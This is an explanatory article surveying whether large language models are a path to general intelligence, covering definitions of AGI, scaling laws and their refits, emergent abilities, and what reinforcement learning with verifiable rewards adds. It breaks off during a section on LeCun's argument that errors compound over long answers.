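# Large language models, general intelligence and the role of language in intelligence

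## What the question asks, and who answers it how

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and usually trained further afterwards. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could handle the range of cognitive tasks people can, including unfamiliar ones. Researchers disagree about whether LLMs are on a path to AGI. Part of the disagreement is about facts, and later sections cover the evidence. Part of it arises because "LLM", "general intelligence" and "on a path" each have several meanings, so a researcher who denies a modest claim is often thought to have denied a much stronger one.

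### How an LLM is made

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. An LLM works on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Software cuts the text into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers. The network passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic, nearly always arranged as a transformer, a design Google researchers introduced in 2017. The output is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris".

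Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training. The model predicts the next token at every position in a huge body of text, and for each prediction the training program computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p was 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1 (in natural logarithms); if p was 0.01, it is about 4.6. The program then changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, a procedure called gradient descent. Nobody has to label the data, because the next token in the text is the correct answer, so developers can use most of the internet and a great many books. Scaling means doing this with more parameters, more data or more computation. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't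 enough*, a mid-2026 overview of the dispute by the AI news site Transformer.

To write, the software picks one token according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A model fresh from pretraining will continue any text, but it is a poor assistant because it may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further. In one method, people rate answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. In another, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks such as writing programs or proofs, and software checks the results and rewards success. Transformer credits this second method with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but says most of the models' knowledge still comes from pretraining. Many current models also write intermediate text, called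 a chain of thought, before the answer.

After that the weights stay fixed. A conversation changes the text the model reads but not the model itself, so it does not learn from its users the way a new employee learns from colleagues. Developers work around this limit in part with memory features, which save notes outside the model and put them back into its input later. Tools let the model write a command, such as a web search or a piece of code, and other software runs it and returns the result as text. For images, extra layers turn patches of a picture into the same kind of number lists that represent tokens. An agent is a model that works through a task in a loop, using tools, until it finishes or stops without finishing.

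"LLM" can mean the bare text predictor, the predictor after reinforcement learning, or the whole product, which can also process images, use tools and keep notes. An objection to the bare predictor may not apply to the whole product.

### What would count as general intelligence

Definitions of AGI fall into roughly three kinds:

- Breadth: the system can do the full range of cognitive tasks that people can.
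- Learning efficiency: the system picks up new skills from little experience, as people do.
- Paid work: the system can do most of the jobs for which employers now pay people.

The first kind is the usual one, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, holds a strict version of it. He requires all human cognitive capabilities, "and I mean all", including the creativity of the best scientists and artists (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). The AI researcher François Chollet is the best-known advocate of the second kind.

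A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. A six-year-old can learn a new game from a few minutes' explanation but could not hold a job. Waymo's self-driving system does a job that people do for pay, but according to Transformer, its model has covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. The article's writer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a driving test in Florida. If a company trained an AI system for every occupation with that much practice, the result might satisfy the paid-work definition and still be a very slow learner. It would also fail Hassabis's test if it never came up with a scientific conjecture of its own.

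This explains how serious people can disagree about whether AGI already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, both of Google, wrote in 2023 that that year's LLMs had already achieved the most important parts of it. Few researchers agreed. IBM's *Beyond big models* quotes Francesca Rossi, who led the survey discussed below, as saying that "different people mean different things when they talk about AGI".

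### Four claims in one phrase

To say that LLMs are "on a path" to AGI can mean at least four things, if one includes the denial:

1. Scaling alone suffices. The present recipe, with more parameters, data and computation, will produce AGI.
2. LLMs plus known additions suffice. The model stays at the centre, and techniques that exist already in some form, such as reinforcement learning, tools and memory, close the gap.
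3. LLMs will be one component. AGI needs some further part of a different kind, and an LLM will work alongside it.
4. LLMs are a dead end. A different kind of system will get there, and LLMs contribute little or nothing to it.

The first claim contains two separate claims. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review, distinguishes whether scaling will keep delivering gains from whether those gains will ever add up to general intelligence. Many people answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

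Hardly anyone now defends scaling alone. *Position* (2026), a position paper in favour of AI agents, cites a 2022 DeepMind paper by Reed and colleagues as an example of this view. Reed and colleagues wrote that scaling data, computation and parameters could produce an agent capable at many tasks and easy to adapt to more, which is a bold claim but stops short of AGI. *Position* makes the second claim, that scaling works but with diminishing returns, and that systems of agents could make up the difference.

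Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, seems to belong there too. Kahn reports that at Davos in January 2026, Amodei predicted that AI models would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two. These forecasts leave open whether scaling alone would be enough, but they allow little time to invent a new kind of system, and Anthropic already trains its models with reinforcement learning and equips them with tools. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, takes a similar but more cautious view. It says the likely architecture of a human-level system is "more concrete than ever (but not certain)", and suggests that models could overcome a shortage of good training text by learning from their own interactions, in simulation and in the real world. It adds that the current paradigm may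 equally run into its natural limits by the end of the decade.

Hassabis stands between the second claim and the third. Kahn's article opens by grouping him with those who assert that LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence, but his own statements are weaker, and it would be wrong to count him as a firm opponent of LLMs. He said that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs" and named the gaps: learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. In a podcast interview that Transformer quotes, he thought it possible that existing techniques would scale up to AGI "with some innovation", and put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%.

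Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whose work in 2012 helped to start the era of scaling, has turned against only the first claim. He describes 2020 to 2025 as the age of scaling and says "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". In those remarks, he leaves open what the research will find and whether an LLM will be part of it.

Yuan Cao, formerly of DeepMind, clearly makes the third claim. He compares an LLM to a net that still has small holes however tightly it is woven. His company, Unreasonable Labs, wants to combine an LLM with a symbolic procedure, a program that handles explicit concepts and rules. The company's early demonstration does not yet prove that the symbolic procedure is needed. The system proposed a strong, light and flexible sheet with a structure like a butterfly's wing. Two journalists from Transformer gave the same problem to an ordinary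 LLM, Claude Opus 4.8, and got a similar proposal that looked passable to them, though neither is an engineer.

Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, comes closest to the fourth. In February 2025 he told AFP, whose story ran in Fortune (2025), that human-level AI would not come from "just scaling up LLMs". Sutskever could agree with that, and perhaps Hassabis could too. By January 2026, LeCun had dropped the qualifier "just". Kahn's report quotes him as saying, "We're never going to get to human-level intelligence by training LLMs". His company is instead building world-model systems, which learn from video to predict what will happen next.

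David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind until 2026, also left to build systems that learn from their own trial and error, without human data. He is more polite about LLMs. When he raised over $1 billion for his company, he wrote that language and code "are in good hands". Transformer traces his outlook to Rich Sutton, his doctoral supervisor and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and to Sutton's hunch that intelligence comes from trying things and seeing what happens. This puts Sutton near the fourth claim, which may surprise readers who know him for the "Bitter Lesson", his thesis that general methods with a lot of computation usually beat attempts to build in human thinking. Supporters of scaling like to cite that thesis, but it favours general methods as a class and doesn't show that predicting human text is the best of them.

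Another possibility fits none of the four. General intelligence may require a new paradigm, and AI systems, rather than people, may discover it. In that case LLMs would be a dead end as a design but would still have helped lead to general intelligence.

Most of the people named here run companies whose value depends on the answer. Forecasts of early AGI help justify enormous spending on data centres, and forecasts that LLMs will stall help raise money for alternatives. These incentives don't make any of them wrong, but they are a reason to ask what researchers with less at stake believe.

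### The AAAI survey

People most often answer that by citing a survey from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main learned society. AAAI (2025) published it in March with a report by a panel of 24 researchers. Of those who answered the question, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

The survey had 475 respondents. About 20% were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate laboratory, and 53% were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and embodiment, where AAAI warns of self-selection. If the share who answered the AGI questions was somewhere in that range, the 76% is a share of about 150 to 260 people. The result is a fair sign of opinion among academics who care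 about the topic, but weak evidence of opinion in the field as a whole, especially at the companies that build the largest models.

Most press coverage did not preserve the question's wording. The Decoder's headline mentioned scepticism about language models achieving AGI but left out scaling. Gizmodo reported that "a panel of hundreds" of researchers thought the field was pursuing AGI the wrong way, which merged the 24 panellists with the 475 respondents. Fortune presented the figure as support for LeCun. It supports what he said in February 2025 but not his later, stronger statement, because someone who expects LLMs to succeed with one more addition could consistently have answered "very unlikely". The result is evidence against the first of the four claims and provides almost no evidence about the other three.

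Another part of the survey gives more evidence on those. Of the respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system with human-level reasoning. In effect, they favored a hybrid in which LLMs are at most one component. They answered before most of the progress that came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and may think differently now. No later survey seems to have repeated either question. The group AI Impacts ran a larger survey, of nearly 3,000 machine-learning researchers, but it is older still, from 2023, and ITU cites it for when AGI might arrive rather than how.

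### Engineering and science

So far the question has been whether this kind of machine, with or without additions, will do what people can do. That is an engineering question. The success of LLMs also raises the scientific question of what it shows about intelligence itself, and answering one doesn't settle the other. An LLM could reach AGI in a way unrelated to how people think. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, suggests in Transformer that humans may not be better learners in general, only better at learning what matters in a human world. If so, a machine could match people without resembling them. LLMs could also stall well short of AGI and still have shown that much of what looked like understanding can be recovered from text.

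Scientists have learned about brains from machines before. Sutton and Andrew Barto described a learning rule called temporal difference learning in the 1980s, years before neuroscientists recognised the same rule in the brain's dopamine system. Researchers still disagree about what LLMs show about intelligence. LeCun said at Davos that LLMs have done so well "because language is easy". On that view, we learn something about language from their success, but little about intelligence. The opposite view is that much of human intelligence resides in language, so a machine that masters language acquires a large part of human intelligence. Both views are consistent with every benchmark score so far, so choosing between them requires evidence about brains, bodies and human history.

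Neither question settles whether the systems are conscious. Definitions of AGI generally concern what a system can do, and some explicitly leave consciousness out. Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI* gives one that assumes nothing about whether the machine is sentient or "actually understands" what it observes. Some theories of consciousness do link it to intelligence. One of them, global workspace theory, holds that the brain's specialised modules share information through a common workspace. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* notes the theory's conjecture that consciousness is integral to high-level intelligence, because new or complicated tasks require awareness. But handling such tasks would not by itself confirm that a machine was conscious, since the machine could instead be a counterexample to the theory.

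## What scaling text prediction delivers

The case for scaling starts from the finding that LLMs with more parameters, trained on more text, are better at predicting unseen text. The improvement is so regular that developers can forecast it with a short formula before training a model. They have no such formula for forecasting whether the model will give sound legal advice or write a correct proof. The dispute about scaling is therefore mostly about whether better prediction leads to better abilities, and how long developers can keep improving prediction by scaling.

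### The scaling law

A model's loss is the average of the penalty −log p over a large sample of text. A loss of 1.94 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the actual next tokens is about 14%. This figure is low partly because much ordinary writing is hard to predict, as readers can check by covering the end of an unfamiliar sentence and trying to guess it.

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find out how loss depends on size and data. The smallest had 70 million parameters and the largest about 16 billion. They fitted this formula to the results:

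L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. A/N^a is the loss that comes from the model's limited size, where A sets how large this loss is and a sets how fast it shrinks as N grows. B/D^b is the corresponding loss from the limited amount of text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, which is the unpredictability of the writing itself. For example, even a very clever reader can't know which name will follow "My sister is called".

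Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The table applies them to two real models and two imaginary successors. The real models are DeepMind's Gopher and the newer Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their conclusions.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
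| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| A hundred times both | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so Gopher and Chinchilla took about the same amount of computation to train. Gopher was too big for the amount of text it was trained on, and nearly all of its avoidable loss comes from the data term. Chinchilla, at a quarter of the size, scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. The formula gives a difference in loss of only about 0.06 between the two, so small differences in loss can matter a great deal.

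The returns diminish, though. Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text takes a hundred times the computation and roughly halves the distance to E, from 0.25 to 0.12. Halving it again takes another hundredfold increase in computation.

Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing size and data in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Earlier work at OpenAI had recommended spending most of any new budget on size. Many developers now use far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the 20-token ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run once customers start using it.

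The constants are in dispute. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the same formula. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. Hoffmann and colleagues have confirmed that one cause of the difference was their fitting program stopping too early. Their paper had also rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. With the new constants, the loss of a Chinchilla-sized run is about 1.97, and a run with ten times the parameters and data has a loss of about 1.89.

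The advice still holds after the correction. The old constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods, and the new ones imply about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that the best ratio hardly changes with the computing budget as long as a and b are nearly equal. Forecasts of the loss are less reliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on larger runs than those used to fit it and found that its errors grew as the difference in computation increased.

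### From loss to abilities

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that the original scaling laws concern only the prediction of text similar to the training text. Treating them as laws about abilities adds a further claim. That claim has some support, because text on the internet records the results of people arguing about politics, doing sums and recalling history, so a model that predicts such text better is also a better model of those results. But the loss is an average over all of this text, and it can fall smoothly while particular abilities change in very different ways.

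*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of apparent examples of emergent abilities. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. Models in the GPT-3 family could barely do three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters, when they improved sharply. Even with 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was to blame. Google's PaLM, with the same basic design and 540 billion parameters, later beat chance, which is a reason to be cautious about claims that LLMs cannot do something in principle.

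*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the sudden jumps in models' scores come from how researchers measure performance. Suppose a model must get all five tokens of an answer right, and gets each one right with probability p. If the tokens are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p^5. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, that chance goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, which on a chart looks like an ability appearing suddenly. The average number of wrong tokens, 5 × (1 − p), falls in a straight line over the same range, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

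Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. The jump disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. With a larger test set, they found that even the small models got a few answers right, which the original tests had been too coarse to detect. Many of the claimed cases came from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and they found that more than 92% of its emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Wei and colleagues had already measured the loss on six of the tasks and reported that it improved in small models whose accuracy was still flat.

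The argument works well for arithmetic, but it does not account for every case. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size, which is good evidence that loss tracks something useful. On eight of the sets, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, models performed no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. That figure depends on the text and tokens used, so it cannot be compared with the losses in the table above. Du and colleagues then rescored the two exam sets by the probability the model gave to the right answer, a measure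 without thresholds, and still found the turning point.

A third account relies partly on chance. Every training run begins with a random seed, a number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. Researchers usually train one model at each size, so they cannot tell how a different seed would have changed the result. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between. The proportion that succeeded rose gradually with model size. Someone who trained one model at each size could see a sudden jump or a smooth climb, depending on the seeds.

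Zhao and colleagues found the same two groups in a real LLM with half a billion parameters. They reset part of its top layers and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. The groups also appeared when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so the scoring rule had not created them. But the groups differed mainly in whether a model had learned to answer in multiple-choice format at all, which is a basic skill. Nobody has trained a frontier model 80 times to see whether the pattern holds there.

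Recent reviews attribute some, but not all, reported jumps in ability to the choice of metric. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists sharp transitions that also appear in continuous measures, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that some jumps persist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable new abilities are. It includes an example that has little to do with model size, in which models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

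This dispute matters less for forecasting than it may seem. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a developer can measure p on small models, extend the curve and predict when larger models will start to get whole answers right. But the developer must already have a test for the ability. If nobody has thought to measure it, there is no curve to extend, and a forecast of the loss does not provide one.

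### Text, money and the floor

The formula assumes a supply of fresh text, but the amount people have written is limited. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that making the best use of computation would require 21.2 trillion tokens for a model with one trillion parameters and 216.2 trillion for one with ten trillion. Epoch AI, the research institute where Besiroglu and colleagues did their re-fit, estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was around 300 trillion tokens, though it might be a third of that or three times as much. One or two more steps of the size shown in the table would exhaust that stock.

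The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel presents the data problem as a debate between a believer and a sceptic in *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023). The sceptic calculates that training an AI to write a scientific paper would take about 10^35 operations, and therefore 100,000 times more good text than exists. The sceptic adds that training on the same text several times, or adding images and video, might double the supply a few times, which is far too little. The believer replies that most web text is junk and that models can produce their own training material, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one.

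The sceptic's calculation now looks wrong. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI system that generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, although a training run of 10^35 operations is still far beyond existing hardware. Whatever those manuscripts are worth, the sceptic was wrong to assume that a model can learn to write papers only by getting better at predicting text. The calculation may still be right about what text prediction could do alone.

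Money limits scaling, but that limit changes over time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years. Hardware gives about 1.5 times more computation per dollar each year, so by then the hundredfold run would cost about 25 times as much as today's, which is a lot to pay to remove half of the remaining avoidable loss. Better algorithms reduce the cost. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of three or more each year. That gain comes from research, however, and larger runs of the same method would not produce it.

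The term E is a different kind of limit. It caps how well anyone can predict the text, and its value depends on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, a 2023 study, fitted the formula to a different collection of web pages and got constants that put E at about 1.87. Nobody has observed a model reach E on any collection, so researchers infer it from the shape of the curve. The original and corrected fits give values of E that differ by 0.13, as much as the formula's predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computation.

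Patel thinks a model at E would be smart enough to automate most cognitive labour. His believer argues that a model has to follow the physics to predict how an argument in a physics textbook will continue. That seems right at E itself, for any kind of reasoning that appears in text often enough to affect the average loss. But a model could be very near E and still be bad at the steps that matter most. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the decisive step in a proof, and that a model gives it a probability of 1% where a mathematician would give 90%. Fixing that weakness would lower the loss by about 0.00045, too little to notice on any of these curves. A tiny further fall in loss could therefore bring a large gain in ability. The formula can't be used to predict whether it will, so diminishing returns in loss are weak evidence of diminishing returns in usefulness.

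### Has scaling hit a plateau?

Ilya Sutskever made his remark about a return to the age of research in an interview with Patel in November 2025. He argued that pretraining had given companies an unusually safe investment, because adding data and computation produced a better model. But data is finite, and the budgets are already huge. He granted that another hundredfold increase would make a difference, but doubted that it would transform what the models can do. He also thinks that models generalise much worse than people, and that scaling won't fix this without new ideas. The scaling law supports his view that a hundredfold increase would make a difference. It would halve the avoidable loss again, though from a smaller starting point. But the law doesn't predict which abilities would result, so it can't be used to judge whether the change would be transformative.

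GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a public test of scaling text prediction. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as its largest model so far and presented it as a step forward in pretraining. By OpenAI's own figures, it solved 36.7% of the problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for its predecessor, GPT-4o. o3-mini, a much cheaper OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, solved 87.3%. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers within five months. The larger model did improve on its predecessor, so progress had not strictly plateaued, but there was now a cheaper way to get more of what customers wanted, at least in mathematics.

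OpenAI seems to have drawn the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, which broke the pattern of earlier generations. Epoch explained that OpenAI could gain more at that point by further training a smaller model, and it expected training computation to grow again with the next generation. These are outside estimates, since OpenAI has not published the figures.

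Progress did not slow down. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model that best fit the known scores. Epoch can therefore compare models that never took the same tests, including old models with new ones for which the old tests are too easy. GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150, though only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. A later Epoch estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year.

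An index of this kind inherits the faults of its benchmarks, including questions that have leaked into the training text. Kearns also warns that when researchers reduce many benchmark scores to one underlying factor, that factor tends to be little more than a proxy for the size of the model. GPT-5 is a partial counterexample, because it scored higher than GPT-4.5 on the index although it was very likely built with less computation.

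For the same reason, the index cannot show that scaling up pretraining still works. Between 2020 and 2023, the best models differed from their predecessors mainly in scale, so a better score was fair evidence that scale had worked. Since 2024, developers have changed model size, text quality, algorithms, the amount of reinforcement learning and the time a model spends on each answer, often together, so a rising score shows only that the combination works. Isolating the effect of pretraining would require comparing models that differ only in pretraining scale and then receive identical further training. Outsiders cannot make that comparison because the leading companies no longer publish the necessary parameter counts, token counts and losses. The scaling law may hold as well as ever for those companies' models. But if GPT-5 performed better with less pretraining, much of the recent gain came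 from other changes, and the main candidate is reinforcement learning.

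## What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add

Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model to reach answers that pass a check, whatever it writes on the way. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. If it adds no new abilities, the finished model is still limited to those it gained in pretraining.

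### How the training works

The Chinese company DeepSeek described a large training run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Newer models have long since overtaken the result, but DeepSeek published enough detail for outsiders to follow each step. The run began with a model that had read 14.8 trillion tokens and had no further training. One step of the run went like this:

1. The training software draws 32 questions with checkable answers, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a programming task with a set of tests.
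2. The model writes 16 answers to each question, each with a chain of thought followed by a final answer. The answers differ because the choice of tokens is partly random.
3. A program checks each final answer against the known result, or runs the code. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. A second reward encourages the model to mark off its reasoning from its answer, but nothing grades the reasoning itself.
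4. The software compares each answer with the other 15 and changes the weights, so that the tokens in better-than-average answers become more probable and those in worse ones less probable.

The size of the push in step 4 is (r − m)/s, where r is the answer's score, m is the group's average score and s is its standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets +3.87. Each correct answer therefore gets a larger push when correct answers are rarer, provided that the model produces at least one.

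DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, which comes to about 5.3 million answers. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run, and the resulting model, R1-Zero, reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each problem. The model's chains of thought grew to thousands of tokens, although it got no reward for length. At one point it began to write "wait" much more often and to go back over its earlier steps. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer late in the run, accuracy rose sharply.

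DeepSeek gives pretraining much of the credit. The pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says that the pretrained model could already produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning identified the good ones and made the model more likely to produce them.

### New ability or better aim?

Identifying the abilities that reinforcement learning created requires knowing what the model could do before. A single attempt at each problem is a poor test, because a model that can solve a problem one time in a hundred will usually fail on a single try. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success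 in 256 attempts is about 92%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and problems with pictures. They used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher at k = 128 than its version trained with reinforcement learning. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

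A made-up example shows how both can happen at once. Suppose a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%, but its average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the original models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for the hardest problems the original model had solved, and found at least one valid chain for five of six AIME problems. The results for code, where guessing hardly helps, followed the same pattern. The original model also gave high probability to answers written by its trained version, though they checked only two problems. Distillation, in which a small model trains on chains of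 thought written by a stronger one, did raise scores at every k.

Several later studies found the same narrowing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of a 14-billion-parameter model by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tested a training method that protects rare correct solutions, and found that most of its advantage came from preserving the ability to solve problems the original model could sometimes solve. That evidence comes from one family of models and two mathematics benchmarks.

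Researchers who trained models for longer got different results. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), Liu and colleagues, who developed a prolonged training method called ProRL, complained that most experiments stop after a few hundred steps, too early for a model to find anything new. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) notes that ProRL extended what models could do on visual puzzles where they had started out weak. In that paper's own experiment, a model trained in stages on a family of artificial puzzles designed to require unfamiliar strategies eventually solved all of them.

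More steps don't help if the model never succeeds. When all 16 answers are wrong, every score equals the average, so every push is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. With a success rate of 1 in 10,000, that happens in 99.8% of groups. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) got around this by finding problems at the edge of a model's ability and training the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the original models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. However, the missing strategies came from the teacher, so this is closer to distillation than to the model discovering them itself.

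The best evidence that reinforcement learning can itself produce new reasoning strategies is *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). They trained a small transformer from scratch on an invented system of symbols, so they knew everything it had seen. One rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". The model had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens, and on the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens. On the two hardest levels, the model solved none of the 32 problems before reinforcement learning, even with 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had formed shortcuts that combined two known rules into a single step it had never seen, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a". The training rewarded only well-formed solutions with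 the right final symbol.

Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a 4-billion-parameter LLM that simplified logical circuits. It also learned shortcuts, including one that the training had neither demonstrated nor required, which it applied correctly on 7 of 9 test circuits. But reinforcement learning never reliably produced shortcuts in the small transformer when its pretraining had presented the rules mostly one at a time rather than in chains of successive reductions.

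Gains and losses can also happen together. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through a training run. The model learned to solve some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a growing number of others, so the gain did not show in the average. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning straight after pretraining raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The narrowing appeared when the model had first trained on worked solutions to the same questions.

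The two camps therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Ordinary reinforcement learning runs on small models mostly make the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already sometimes reach, and some rare solutions are lost. Under better conditions, reinforcement learning also combines skills learned in pretraining into new procedures. None of these experiments used a frontier model, and the large companies may train for far longer and on far more varied tasks.

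Solving a problem once in 1,024 attempts does not by itself show that the ability was "already in" the original model. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, a program that typed at random would eventually write any given proof. Pass@k is also useful in practice only if something can pick out the correct attempt.

Higher accuracy at each step matters most in long tasks. If a task has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it finishes without an error in 0.5% of attempts. At 99% per step, it finishes without an error in 61%.

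### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun has used the same multiplication as an argument against LLMs. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course. An answer of n tokens then stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With e at 1%, that is about 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun concludes that any system which writes one token after another must fail at long answers, however good it is at short ones. (His wider case doesn't depend on this. In a debate with the physicist Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, which The Decoder reported, he objected that predicting tokens works for words but not for the continuous physical world.)

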